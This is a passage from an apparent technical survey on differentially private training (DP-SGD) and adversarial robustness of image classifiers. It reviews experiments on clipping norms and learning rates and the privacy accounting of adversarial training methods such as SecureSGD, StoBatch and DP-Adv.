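| 26% | 97% | 89% | 54% | 2% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 51% | 1% |
| 62% | 94% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
| 75% | 86% | 1% | 46% | 0% |

The CIFAR-10 network never scored above 3% under attack, but we can infer little about the effect of privacy from this because there was no ordinary network to compare it with. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also fail almost completely under attack, as Song and colleagues' network did at twice the radius.

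On MNIST images without padding, a privately trained network lost only two percentage points of accuracy under attack. The attack radius was about a sixth of the 0.1 at which Tursynbek and colleagues found a large gap, so the two results are compatible. At 75% padding, the network still classified 86% of unchanged digits correctly, but only 1% of attacked ones. The theory predicts this when the class pattern is weak. However, a smaller digit would probably make any network easier to attack, since the attacker has less signal to overcome and can still change every pixel. Only a comparison with non-private networks on the same padded images could separate the effect of private training from that of the smaller digit.

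Xu and Chen also varied the number of training images of the digit 5, while every other digit had 3,000. With 3,000 images of the digit 5, accuracy on that digit was 97% both with and without the attack. With 500 images, it was 93% clean and 83% under attack, and with 100 images it was 71% and 60%. Rare classes therefore lost accuracy in both respects, which also fits the theory. On artificial data that matched the theory's assumptions, more privacy noise increased the loss under attack for some groups of examples but not for all. (A further experiment, in which they fine-tuned pretrained networks on rotated images, measured only clean accuracy.)

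### When noise helps

Privacy noise can also improve a network's accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar two-layer network whose inputs contain one patch of signal and one of noise. When the signal is weak, ordinary gradient descent can fit the training set by memorising the noise in individual examples, and the network then does poorly on new inputs. Adding privacy noise to the gradients can prevent this.

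The noise helps because the activation function is a smoothed ReLU, which is almost flat for small positive inputs and becomes a straight line above a threshold. A filter that responds weakly to the signal is on the flat part, so its gradient is tiny and it learns very slowly. Random noise pushes some filters over the threshold, and they then learn the signal quickly. Under the paper's assumptions, the test error is at least 11% without noise and at most 1% with it. Xu and Chen use the ordinary ReLU, which has the same slope for every positive input, so their filters have no threshold of this kind.

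In Shi and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 numbers per patch, networks trained with and without privacy noise did equally well when the data contained little noise. At the highest level of data noise, the network trained with privacy noise reached 95% test accuracy, compared with 75% for the ordinary one. But the privacy in these simulations may be weak. Putting the simulation settings into the paper's formula gives ε ≈ 42 after 100 steps at δ = 10⁻⁵. The algorithm also does not clip gradients, so its guarantee depends on the length of the signal and the noise level in the data, which a real hospital could not assume it knew.

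Xu and Chen reconcile the two results by saying that noise helps when the input dimension is very high and harms fairness and robustness when it is moderate. The theorem by Shi and colleagues does require the input dimension d to exceed a constant times m⁴n², where m is the number of filters and n is the number of training examples. With the simulation's 100 filters and 1,000 examples, that is at least 10¹⁴, so the simulations are far outside the range the theorem covers. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) analyses noisy gradient descent on another two-layer network and, according to Shi and colleagues, concludes that private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training.

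These results also concern different kinds of perturbation. Shi and colleagues' networks face random noise in the data, not adversarial attacks. A network can handle random noise well and still fail against perturbations chosen to fool it. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out across a filter's weights, but an attacker can match each change to the sign of its weight so that the effects add up.

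### Sharpness of the loss

Researchers have also asked whether DP-SGD leads training to sharper or flatter parts of the loss. Sharpness measures how strongly the training loss curves as the weights change, in the direction of greatest curvature (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives). Tursynbek and colleagues instead measured how the loss curves as the input image changes, and found the largest curvature about 100 times higher for the private MNIST network.

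Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable on a simple bowl-shaped loss once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. At η = 0.1, the threshold is 20, and at a sharpness of 30 each step overshoots the bottom and ends up twice as far away on the other side. When each step uses the full dataset, neural networks tend to become sharper until they reach this threshold, then hover around it without diverging.

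Earlier work disagreed about whether private training ends in sharper or flatter regions of the loss surface. Hussain and Fang (2025), in *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, measured sharpness throughout training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a small fully connected network, C = 3 and ε between 16 and 64. In most settings, private training stayed flatter than ordinary training, and more noise made it flatter still. At the largest learning rate for gradient descent, however, sharpness settled above the non-private threshold, and the gap was widest at ε = 64, the weakest privacy they tried. With the Adam optimiser, sharpness in private training never reached the corresponding threshold.

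The flatter solutions may partly reflect unfinished training. Private runs with small learning rates were still becoming sharper when they ended after 5,000 passes through the data, and Hussain and Fang suggest that longer runs could reach the sharp solutions others have reported. They left out budgets below ε = 16 because training was too slow, so their results don't cover the ε of about 3 to 5 used in the attack experiments.

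They also did not attack their networks, and low sharpness would not guarantee robustness. Multiplying the linear classifier's weights by ten makes the loss on a correctly classified image almost flat in both the weights and the pixels, but does not change the image's distance to the decision boundary.

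## How the clipping norm and learning rate change a private model's robustness

Two runs of DP-SGD with the same privacy budget can produce models that differ greatly in robustness. Neither the clipping norm C nor the learning rate η affects the budget, and η only rescales a noisy gradient that is already private. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tests this with a privacy audit, which plants extra records in the training data and infers a lower bound on ε from how easily an attacker can detect them. With a claimed ε of 8, the lower bound was 6.679 at C = 1 and 6.678 at C = 10, and changing the learning rate made no substantial difference.

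Earlier MNIST studies, which found that privacy makes models easier to attack, kept the learning rate η fixed. In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2023) varied η and the clipping norm C together and found private models that were more robust than non-private ones, without adversarial training. They suggest that poorly chosen settings explain the earlier results. However, the privacy accounting covers only one training run, and Demelius et al. (2025) stress in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* that any tuning leaks additional information.

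### Automatic clipping

When C is smaller than every gradient, DP-SGD shrinks all of them to length C, and only the product ηC matters. Halving C and doubling η leaves each step unchanged. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, use this to remove C altogether. Their method divides each gradient by its own length plus a small constant, usually 0.01:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2+0.01} + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right).$$

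No rescaled gradient is longer than 1, so the privacy guarantee is the same as for ordinary clipping with C = 1. The gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −2) from the earlier DP-SGD example have lengths of 0.998, 0.980 and 0.995 after rescaling. Ordinary clipping would leave the second at its original length of 0.5.

Automatic clipping saves a lot of tuning, because accuracy can be very sensitive to the clipping norm C. Bu and colleagues cite an ImageNet network whose accuracy fell from 45% to 31% when C was doubled and to 0.1% when it was quadrupled. On CIFAR-10 with pretrained features and ε = 2, automatic clipping reached 92.70% accuracy, compared with 92.44% for ordinary clipping. With optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop, which divide each step by the typical size of recent gradients, a small C cancels out and does not affect the step size.

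The constant 0.01 is included because gradients of exactly equal length can stall training. If one class pushes a parameter up and the other pushes it down by the same amount, the parameter does not change even though the true gradient is not zero. Bu and colleagues call this the "lazy region".

A very small clipping norm C also favours easy examples. Suppose an easy example has a gradient of length 0.2 and a hard one has a gradient of length 5. With C = 1, the easy gradient keeps its full length and the hard one keeps 20%. With C = 0.1, the easy gradient keeps 50% and the hard one keeps 2%. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that tighter privacy made gradients longer, especially on hard examples, and that a larger C then often gave better accuracy. Automatic clipping roughly matched a tuned C on easier tasks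 but did clearly worse on harder ones, such as recognising 397 types of scene under tight privacy. The experiments measured only clean accuracy, so they do not show which C is best for robustness.

### A model with an easy class and a hard class

Bu and Zhang's theory builds on a data model from *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on why adversarial training harms some classes more than others. The data has two equally common classes and d independent Gaussian features. Every feature has mean −μ and standard deviation s in the negative class, and mean μ and standard deviation Ks in the positive class. Since K > 1, the positive class is more spread out and harder to classify.

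The classifier gives every feature a weight of 1 and labels an input positive if x₁ + … + x_d + b > 0. Because all the features behave alike, equal weights are best both with and without an attacker, so only the intercept b is left to choose. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of ρ does most damage by shifting every feature by ρ towards the other class. The share of inputs misclassified under this attack is

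$$R_\rho(b)=\tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-d(\mu-\rho)}{s\sqrt d}\right)+\tfrac12\Phi\!\left(\frac{-b-d(\mu-\rho)}{Ks\sqrt d}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term comes from the negative class and the second from the positive class. The intercept that minimises this error is

$$b_\rho=\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d(\mu-\rho)-K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2(\mu-\rho)^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\,d\,s^2\ln K}{K^2-1}}.$$

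As ρ grows, b_ρ falls and the decision boundary moves towards the hard class. With two features and Bu and Zhang's values of μ = 1, s = 0.2 and K = 4, the most accurate boundary on unchanged data crosses the diagonal at about (−0.55, −0.55), close to the compact negative class centred on (−1, −1). An attack with ρ = 0.3 can change the sum of the two features by 0.6, which is 2.1 standard deviations of the sum for the negative class but only 0.5 for the positive class. A robust boundary therefore has to be farther from the negative class.

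| Intercept b | Radius at which it is optimal | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0 | 99.81% | 92.3% |
| 1.00 | 0.075 | 99.79% | 95.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.3 | 99.57% | 98.1% |

The added robustness makes the model less accurate on the hard class, whose clean error rises from 0.31% to 0.86% between the first and last rows. The easy class's clean error falls from 0.07% to almost zero. If scans of diseased lungs vary more than scans of healthy ones, the hospital's robust classifier would miss more disease on unaltered scans. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised the clean error from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars.

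### How clipping can produce a robust intercept

Each example's gradient with respect to b is a single number, which pushes b up for positive examples and down for negative ones. Bu and Zhang argue that without clipping, the positive class has the larger total gradient at b_ρ, so training pushes b up towards b₀, the most accurate intercept. If C is small enough, every gradient has length C after clipping, so the two classes' gradients cancel and training can stay at b_ρ.

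Two theorems describe what happens if private training ends at an intercept b_DP below b₀:

- **Theorem 2** states that for some attack radius above zero, b_DP gives the most robust of all linear classifiers.
- **Theorem 3** fixes the radius ρ and assumes that ρ(K² + 1)/(2K) is less than |μ − ρ| + |μ|. If b_DP lies between b_ρ and b₀, the private classifier is more robust than the most accurate one. Any intercept with better clean accuracy than b_DP then has worse robust accuracy, so the private classifier is Pareto optimal among these classifiers.

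In the example, the condition in Theorem 3 holds for any radius below 0.64, so the classifier in the middle row of the table is the kind the theorem describes for ρ = 0.3. Bu and Zhang also ran DP-SGD on 10,000 simulated data points with ε = 15 and δ = 10⁻⁴. The private intercept ended close to the optimal intercept for a radius of 0.075.

Neither theorem uses the privacy guarantee, so both would apply equally to a non-private classifier with the same intercept. They relate to privacy only through the argument that clipping keeps b below b₀, and this argument is incomplete. If every gradient has length C, as in the lazy region, and the classes are equally common, the classes' effects on b cancel at every intercept, including b₀. Clipping therefore does not favor a robust value of b, and the final intercept depends on the starting point, the learning rate and the noise.

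The direction of the unclipped push also depends on the loss and the size of the weights. With logistic loss and both weights fixed at 1, the easy class pushes harder at b₀, and training without clipping would settle at about b = 0.2 in the example. This is well below b₀, so a non-private classifier could also meet the condition of Theorem 2.

Theorem 2 also allows intercepts that give useless classifiers. Xu and colleagues considered only radii below μ, because at ρ = μ the attacker can make the centres of the two classes coincide. Bu and Zhang drop this limit. In the example, the radius reaches μ at an intercept of about −0.49, so the theorem is informative only for intercepts between −0.49 and 1.09. An intercept of −10 also meets the theorem's condition, but that classifier labels almost every input negative and is right only half the time.

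Training changes only b, so the analysis leaves out the noisy weights that Xu and Chen say cause the loss of robustness. The clipping argument also sets the noise to zero, on the grounds that noise adds variance to the gradient without changing its average.

### Linear layers on CIFAR-10 features

Bu and Zhang's strongest experimental results use a setup from *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2020). It freezes SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, and uses DP-SGD to train only a linear layer that maps the network's features to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Tramèr and Boneh reached 92.7% clean accuracy this way at ε = 2. The private images affect only the linear layer, so the rest of the network contains no privacy noise.

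Bu and Zhang used automatic clipping to vary the learning rate while keeping ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They then attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 84.36% | 75.45% |
| 0.008 | 87.33% | 78.92% |
| 0.016 | 89.45% | 81.03% |
| 0.031 | 90.76% | 80.96% |
| 0.063 | 91.76% | 78.87% |
| 0.125 | 92.50% | 72.77% |
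| 0.25 | 92.54% | 58.29% |
| 0.5 | 92.70% | 26.97% |

Increasing the learning rate from 0.016 to 0.5 raises clean accuracy by about 3 points but lowers robust accuracy by 54 points, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would select the least robust model in the table. The most robust non-private model in the same experiment scored 79.57% under attack and 94.31% on unchanged images. At this radius, the best private model was about 1.5 points more robust and 5 points less accurate.

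The private model leads by much more at larger radii. The next table compares models tuned for robust accuracy at 2/255 with models that use Tramèr and Boneh's settings, which they chose for clean accuracy. None of the models had adversarial training.

| ℓ∞ radius | Private (ε = 2), tuned for robustness | Private (ε = 2), tuned for accuracy | Non-private, tuned for robustness | Non-private, tuned for accuracy |
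|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 89.69% | 92.87% | 94.29% | 94.55% |
| 2/255 | 81.05% | 33.21% | 79.79% | 59.56% |
| 4/255 | 68.85% | 0.16% | 53.56% | 15.99% |
| 8/255 | 39.63% | 0.00% | 8.14% | 0.00% |

Two models with the same privacy guarantee have robust accuracies of 68.85% and 0.16% at a perturbation size of 4/255. The less robust model was tuned for accuracy and used a clipping norm C of 0.1 and a learning rate η of 4, so ηC was 0.4. The paper's appendix gives two different settings for the more robust model, and only one of them, C = 0.25 and η = 0.0625, agrees with the learning-rate table. With that setting, ηC is about 0.016, roughly 26 times smaller.

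Bu and Zhang's theorems cannot explain this difference, because here training changes the weights as well as the intercept. Xu and Chen's account may explain part of it, since the noise that DP-SGD adds to the weights at each step is proportional to ηC. Among the accuracy-tuned private models, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 0.16% at ε = 2, 9.69% at ε = 4 and 28.09% at ε = 8, so less noise went with more robustness. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because non-private training adds none and its robust accuracy at 2/255 still fell from 79.57% to 41.75% as the learning rate rose from 0.0625 to 2.

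With settings tuned for robustness, the privacy budget made little difference, and robust accuracy at 4/255 was between 68.85% and 71.08% for ε from 2 to 8. Bu and Zhang also searched for the most accurate settings themselves. With those settings, the private models' robust accuracy at 4/255 was 1.61% at ε = 2, 5.27% at ε = 4 and 4.29% at ε = 8, compared with 12.00% for the non-private model. This agrees with the earlier attack studies. Developers who tune only for accuracy can easily end up with a private model that is less robust than a non-private one.

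Gradient masking probably does not explain the robust model's scores. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, also gave 68.85% at 4/255, and the model's accuracy fell to 1.20% at 16/255 with no sign of a plateau. However, all the reported attacks follow gradients, so the boundary attack would be a stronger check.

Bu and Zhang conclude that private networks can be Pareto optimal in clean and robust accuracy, but they compare them only with non-private models trained without adversarial training. A non-private linear layer with adversarial training beat a private one on both measures.

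### Networks in which every layer is trained

The results are less consistent when private training changes more than a linear layer. Bu and Zhang trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, using settings that Tramèr and Boneh had chosen for accuracy. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, robust accuracy was 82.06% for the non-private network, 77.67% for the private one at ε = 2, and 85.82% at ε = 8. On Fashion-MNIST at 4/255, it was 69.75% for the private network at ε = 2 and 64.46% for the non-private one, although the private network's clean accuracy was about 4 points lower. A private network can therefore be more robust even when all of its layers are trained with noise, at least for small networks and simple images.

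Bu and Zhang also trained two larger networks on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of faces, to predict whether a person is smiling. One was ResNet18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, and the other was a small vision transformer with 6 million. Both were pretrained on ImageNet, but this time private training updated every layer.

| Network and test | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Non-private |
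|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 80.10% | 85.10% | 88.48% | 91.91% |
| ResNet18, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | 1.26% | 0.47% | 1.03% | 1.19% |
| ResNet18, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet18, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 47.02% | 56.92% | 57.40% | 66.89% |
| Vision transformer, clean | 92.30% | 92.33% | 92.09% | 92.87% |
| Vision transformer, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | 1.42% | 2.02% | 10.35% | 0.08% |
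| Vision transformer, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Bu and Zhang describe the private networks as almost as robust as the non-private ones, if not more so. Under the ℓ∞ attacks, this is true mainly because all the networks fail. Random guessing between two classes would score about 50%, so an accuracy of 1% means that the attacker can choose almost every answer. The only score above about 2% is the vision transformer's 10.35% at ε = 8, and it falls to zero at an attack radius of 4/255.

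The ℓ2 attack is more informative because it can show differences in robustness between the networks. The private ResNet18 was clearly less robust to it, and its lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. The non-private network still correctly classified about 73% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 59% for the private network at ε = 2 and 65% at ε = 8.

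Bu and Zhang did not search carefully for robust settings on CelebA, so better ones may exist. Their evidence that privacy need not reduce robustness is strongest for a linear layer trained on fixed features. It does not show that careful tuning can make a large network robust when DP-SGD trains all of its layers.

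## Adversarial training inside DP-SGD and its privacy accounting

Tuning can make a private model more robust, but the standard defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. The obvious way to do this privately is to attack each record in the batch, then clip the gradients of the attacked versions and add noise, as in ordinary DP-SGD. This adds no privacy loss as long as the attack on each record uses no other record's data. Several natural variations and at least one published algorithm break that condition.

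### The sensitivity argument

The accounting for DP-SGD depends on one fact about the gradients, that adding or removing a record shifts their clipped sum by at most C, so it does not matter how the trainer computed each gradient. The argument for adversarial training has five steps.

1. Take the current weights θ as known to the attacker. As *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) notes, the standard analysis already assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate result of training, so using θ to build a perturbation reveals nothing new.
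2. For each record in the batch, compute the perturbed input x′ from that record's own x and y, the weights θ and fresh random numbers (for example, a random starting point for PGD).
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′ and clip it to length C.
4. Now remove Alice's record. Her term disappears from the sum, and every other term stays the same because no other record's perturbation depended on hers. The sum therefore shifts by at most C.
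5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, as before. The sampling rate, noise multiplier and number of steps are the same as in plain DP-SGD, so ε is the same too.

Suppose Alice's scan has the gradient (3, 4) and its adversarial version has the gradient (6, 8). With C = 1, both become (0.6, 0.8) after clipping. In the analysis by He et al. of adversarial training without clipping, ε grew with the size of the adversarial gradients, but here clipping limits their norm to C.

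The argument does not depend on the quality of the attack, so a weak or badly coded PGD reduces robustness but does not weaken privacy. Nor does it depend on the choice of accountant. According to *Beyond Membership* (2025), industry and academia have largely moved from the moments accountant to numerical methods that give tighter bounds, and these need only the same limit on the shift.

The privacy guarantee covers only the model's weights, not the adversarial examples generated during training. An adversarial image at a radius of 8/255 looks almost identical to the original, so a hospital that saves adversarial scans for debugging and later shares them essentially reveals its patients' original scans.

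### Several copies of each record

Trainers often want more than one perturbed copy of each record. De and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2022, called augmentation multiplicity, for ordinary changes such as flips and crops. The trainer averages the gradients of all the copies of a record and clips the average once. With M copies per record, adversarial training inside DP-SGD looks like this:

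```
Fix in advance: sampling rate q, divisor L, steps T, learning rate η,
                clipping norm C, noise multiplier σ, radius ρ, copies M

θ ← random weights
repeat T times:
    B ← draw each record independently with probability q
    for each record i in B:
        for j = 1 to M:
            x_ij ← PGD(x_i, y_i, θ, ρ, fresh random start)
        g_i ← average over j of ∇θ ℓ(θ, x_ij, y_i)
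        g_i ← g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖ / C)
    S ← sum of all g_i + Gaussian noise (standard deviation σC per coordinate)
    θ ← θ − (η / L) · S
return θ
```

Alice's record affects the update only through the vector g_i, whose norm is at most C, so the privacy budget is the same for one copy or a hundred. Wu and colleagues use this in DP-CERT, a method for training private models with certified radii, and state that it "requires no special accounting". The copies can be adversarial or just noisy. The loss can also include extra terms, such as a penalty on the difference between the model's outputs for the original and the copy, as long as each term involves only one record.

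Wu and colleagues do not claim a smaller ε for the random noise they add to images, although that noise might provide some privacy, because they also train on the original images. They would also have to bound each image's norm to count the noise toward the privacy guarantee, which would hurt accuracy.

### Variations that break the argument

For a batch of 500 records, the table gives the largest possible shift in the clipped sum when the hospital removes Alice's record. Typical shifts would be much smaller, but a DP guarantee has to cover the worst case.

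| Variation | Largest shift | Does the usual ε still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing each record's own earlier perturbation | C | Yes |
| Clipping eight copies separately, then averaging them | C | Yes |
| Clipping eight copies separately, then adding them | 8C | No |
| Batch normalisation | 999C | No |
| One shared perturbation computed from the whole batch | 999C | No |
| Attacking a model trained without DP on the same records | 1,000C | No |

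**Separate clipping.** If the trainer clips the gradients of eight copies of Alice's scan separately and adds them all to the sum, she can shift it by up to 8C. Noise of σC then protects her only as well as a noise multiplier of σ/8 would. Dividing her total by eight fixes this. A trainer might also generate the copies before training and add them to the dataset as separate records, which DP-SGD samples independently. Alice is then a group of eight, and her guarantee weakens like that of a patient who contributes several scans. Ganesh's method gives a tighter bound for DP-SGD than the general group-privacy formula, and Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2025) derive tight bounds in *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd*.

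Many image networks use **batch normalisation**, which rescales their internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal warn that this can break DP because each record's gradient then depends on the others. Removing Alice removes her own term, of length up to C, and can also change each of the other 499 terms by up to 2C. In adversarial training the dependence enters twice, since the attack also runs through the network. The running averages that batch normalisation saves with the model also leak information, because the trainer computes them from private data without noise. Normalising each image separately avoids these problems.

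Attackers sometimes look for a single perturbation that fools the model on many images. To train against such a perturbation, the trainer computes it from the whole batch, so each image influences the gradients of all the others. The trainer can add the same random pattern to every image without causing this problem, as long as the pattern does not depend on the data.

To save time, a trainer could craft the adversarial examples in advance on a separate source model. If that model was trained on the same scans without DP, Alice's scan affected its weights and, through them, everyone's perturbations. This is worse than batch normalisation because her scan then affects every step, including the 99% in which DP-SGD does not sample it, so the accounting can no longer count the privacy gained from random sampling. A source model causes no problem if it was trained only on public data, or if it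 was trained with DP and the trainer adds its privacy loss to the total.

**Stored perturbations.** Starting Alice's attack from the perturbation found the last time she was drawn can save several PGD steps without weakening the privacy guarantee. That perturbation depends on her scan, earlier weights and earlier random choices, but not directly on other patients' scans. Each batch is still drawn independently at random, and if Alice is in it, she still shifts the gradient sum by at most C. The trainer must keep the stored perturbations secret and match them to the right record. If the code stores them by position in the batch, Bob's attack may start from Alice's perturbation, and his gradient then depends on her scan.

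When records influence one another, the trainer can clip the gradient of the whole batch instead. As *DataGuard* (2026) explains, the clipped batch gradient has length at most C whatever the data, so changing one record moves it by at most 2C. But the useful signal is also capped at C, compared with up to 500C when the trainer clips 500 records separately, and the noise must be twice as large for the same protection. *DataGuard* cites work that reached similar accuracy this way, but with more rounds of training.

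### Computing time

An attack with K steps adds K forward and backward passes per record. This slows DP-SGD by a much smaller proportion than ordinary SGD, because DP-SGD is already slow. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that an epoch of DP-SGD takes 10 to 30 times as long as an epoch of SGD. Most of DP-SGD's extra time goes to clipping, because common software does not give easy access to each example's gradient, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out.

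The attack steps don't have this problem because they need gradients with respect to the images. Each image affects only its own loss, so one ordinary backward pass produces all of these gradients. If an ordinary pass takes 1 unit of compute, a DP-SGD step takes 10 to 30 units and seven attack steps add about 7. Adversarial training would therefore make DP-SGD roughly 23% to 70% slower.

Using multiple copies multiplies both parts of the computation. Eight copies, each with its own seven-step attack, would take roughly 136 to 296 units. Wu and colleagues advise against adversarial copies in private training because they found that copies with random noise gave similar certified robustness with much less computation.

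### SecureSGD

*Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2019) proposed SecureSGD, the first algorithm meant to give both a privacy guarantee and provable robustness. It trains the weights with DP-SGD, without adversarial examples, and adds Gaussian noise to the first hidden layer during training and at test time. Averaging many noisy predictions gives a certified radius. A vector r assigns more noise to the neurons that affect the loss most, which Phan and colleagues consider the most vulnerable to attack.

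To find r, they take a pretrained model and average the size of the loss gradient at each neuron over the whole private training set. They argue that this "does not risk any privacy leakage" because r only provides robustness. The sensitivity argument shows that this is wrong. The hidden-layer noise affects every record's gradient during training, and the amount of noise depends on r, which is computed from every record. Removing Alice therefore changes r and all the terms in the sum. Users also need r to run the model at test time, so it has to be published, and they add no noise to it. One record in 50,000 probably changes r very little, but the stated ε does not cover that change.

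The trainer could easily repair the flaw by computing r from public images or by giving every neuron equal noise. Phan and colleagues tested a version with the second repair. On MNIST, SecureSGD's accuracy under attack was on average 10.7 points higher than that of plain DP-SGD and 2.9 points higher than that of the equal-noise version, so the repair would keep most of the gain over DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, the two leads were 3.8 and 2.7 points, so it would keep little of the gain. Raising the privacy budget ε from 0.2 to 2 on MNIST had a larger effect than either change in method, adding almost 30 points.

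### StoBatch

*Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) presents StoBatch, an algorithm that adds noise to the training data once, at the start, and does not clip gradients. It relies on post-processing. If the noisy images are already private, the trainer can craft any number of adversarial examples from them and train for any number of epochs without using more of the privacy budget.

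StoBatch trains an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, and a classifier that takes the compressed images as input. It trains the autoencoder with the functional mechanism, which approximates the loss by a simple polynomial in the weights and adds Laplace noise to the polynomial's coefficients. It trains the classifier in a similar way, because the classifier's loss uses the true labels. At each step, StoBatch attacks a batch of noisy images with several methods and a randomly chosen radius. The attacks use the class that the model predicts, because using the true label could reveal it. Each record stays in one fixed batch, so several machines can train on different batches at once. Training for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 200 attack steps took about three days on four GPUs, and would have taken over 30 days one batch at a time.

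StoBatch's reported gains over SecureSGD are large. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, with an ℓ∞ radius equal to a tenth of the brightness range, StoBatch scored 82.7% under attack and SecureSGD scored 41.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, StoBatch averaged 29.8% under attack, compared with 9.0%.

StoBatch's privacy and robustness are both open to doubt. Its published pseudocode draws one noise vector and adds it to every image. Anyone who had the noisy images and knew one original could subtract to find the noise, then recover the other originals. The post-processing argument needs fresh noise for each image. A network can also learn to cancel a constant offset, which may partly explain why StoBatch stays so accurate at ε = 0.2. StoBatch also reuses one draw of the noise that protects the labels at every step, while the values it should hide keep changing, so subtracting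 the updates from two passes over the same batch removes the noise.

StoBatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 4.8 points when the attack radius grew from about 6/255 to 64/255, which is eight times the usual radius. SecureSGD lost 25 points over the same range. The small drop suggests gradient masking, and all four attacks in the experiments rely on gradients.

### DP-Adv and the dispute over its guarantee

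In 2021, Zhiqi Bu, Ping Li and Weijie Zhao proposed DP-Adv, which follows the pseudocode above with one copy per record. It replaces each example in the batch with its adversarial version and then runs DP-SGD as usual. They reported that it was more accurate and robust than StoBatch.

In *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024), Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis tested DP-Adv on three datasets with a small convolutional network. The figures below are accuracies in per cent.

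| Dataset and settings | DP-SGD, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust | DP-Adv, clean | DP-Adv, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (ε = 1, ρ = 0.25) | 94.7 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 73.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (ε = 1, ρ = 0.15) | 81.9 | 85.7 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 3, ρ = 8/255) | 54.6 | 66.0 | 33.7 | 43.1 | 24.4 |

DP-Adv is less robust than adversarial training without privacy on all three datasets, and on two of them it also has lower clean accuracy than plain DP-SGD. Thakkar and colleagues do not report the robust accuracy of plain DP-SGD, so the table does not show how much robustness the adversarial examples added.

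Their main concern is that DP-Adv lacks a formal privacy guarantee, and they say that anonymous reviewers of the original paper had similar worries. Wu and colleagues, in contrast, see no extra privacy loss when the trainer averages the gradients of a record's copies before clipping, and DP-Adv is the case of a single copy. The sensitivity argument shows that Wu and colleagues are right.

PGD is a non-private optimiser, as Thakkar and colleagues object, but its output leaves the computation only through the noisy sum of clipped gradients. DP-SGD also computes each ordinary gradient non-privately before clipping it and adding noise.

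They also raise a concern about group privacy, because the many adversarial examples made from one scan during a run might together reveal more than the scan alone. Group privacy would matter only if those examples entered the dataset as separate records. With q = 1% and 10,000 steps, DP-Adv would attack Alice's scan about 100 times, but plain DP-SGD would also use it about 100 times, and the accounting covers all 10,000 steps.

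Finally, they suggest that DP-Adv falls outside the usual definition because the training data change at every epoch. But the private dataset stays the same, and the trainer applies a different function to it at each step. Composition theorems allow that function to depend on everything published so far.

DP-Adv is private because its pre-processing treats each record separately. The defence of DP-Adv that Thakkar and colleagues describe is also flawed. It relies on the post-processing property to conclude that pre-processing the data cannot affect privacy, but that property covers computations on an output that is already private, whereas PGD runs on the raw records. Pre-processing can affect privacy, as the shared perturbation shows.

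Thakkar and colleagues tested privacy empirically with a membership inference attack that thresholds the model's confidence. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right about 50% to 52% of the time for each class, close to random guessing, against both DP-Adv and plain DP-SGD. They conclude that DP-Adv is as private as a non-robust private model, but acknowledge that a firm claim would need a proof.

The conclusion is right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Under pure DP, an attacker who faces equal numbers of members and non-members could be right up to 95% of the time at ε = 3 and 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, so the result is consistent with almost any privacy budget. A weak attack can also fail against a model that leaks. *Adversary Instantiation* measured the leakage of MNIST models trained with ε = 2 and found that it depended heavily on the attacker's power, with the most realistic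 attacker learning far less than the guarantee allows. The group privacy test was also flawed because it treated each class as a group, when the concern was the many adversarial versions of a single image.

### Dividing by the batch size

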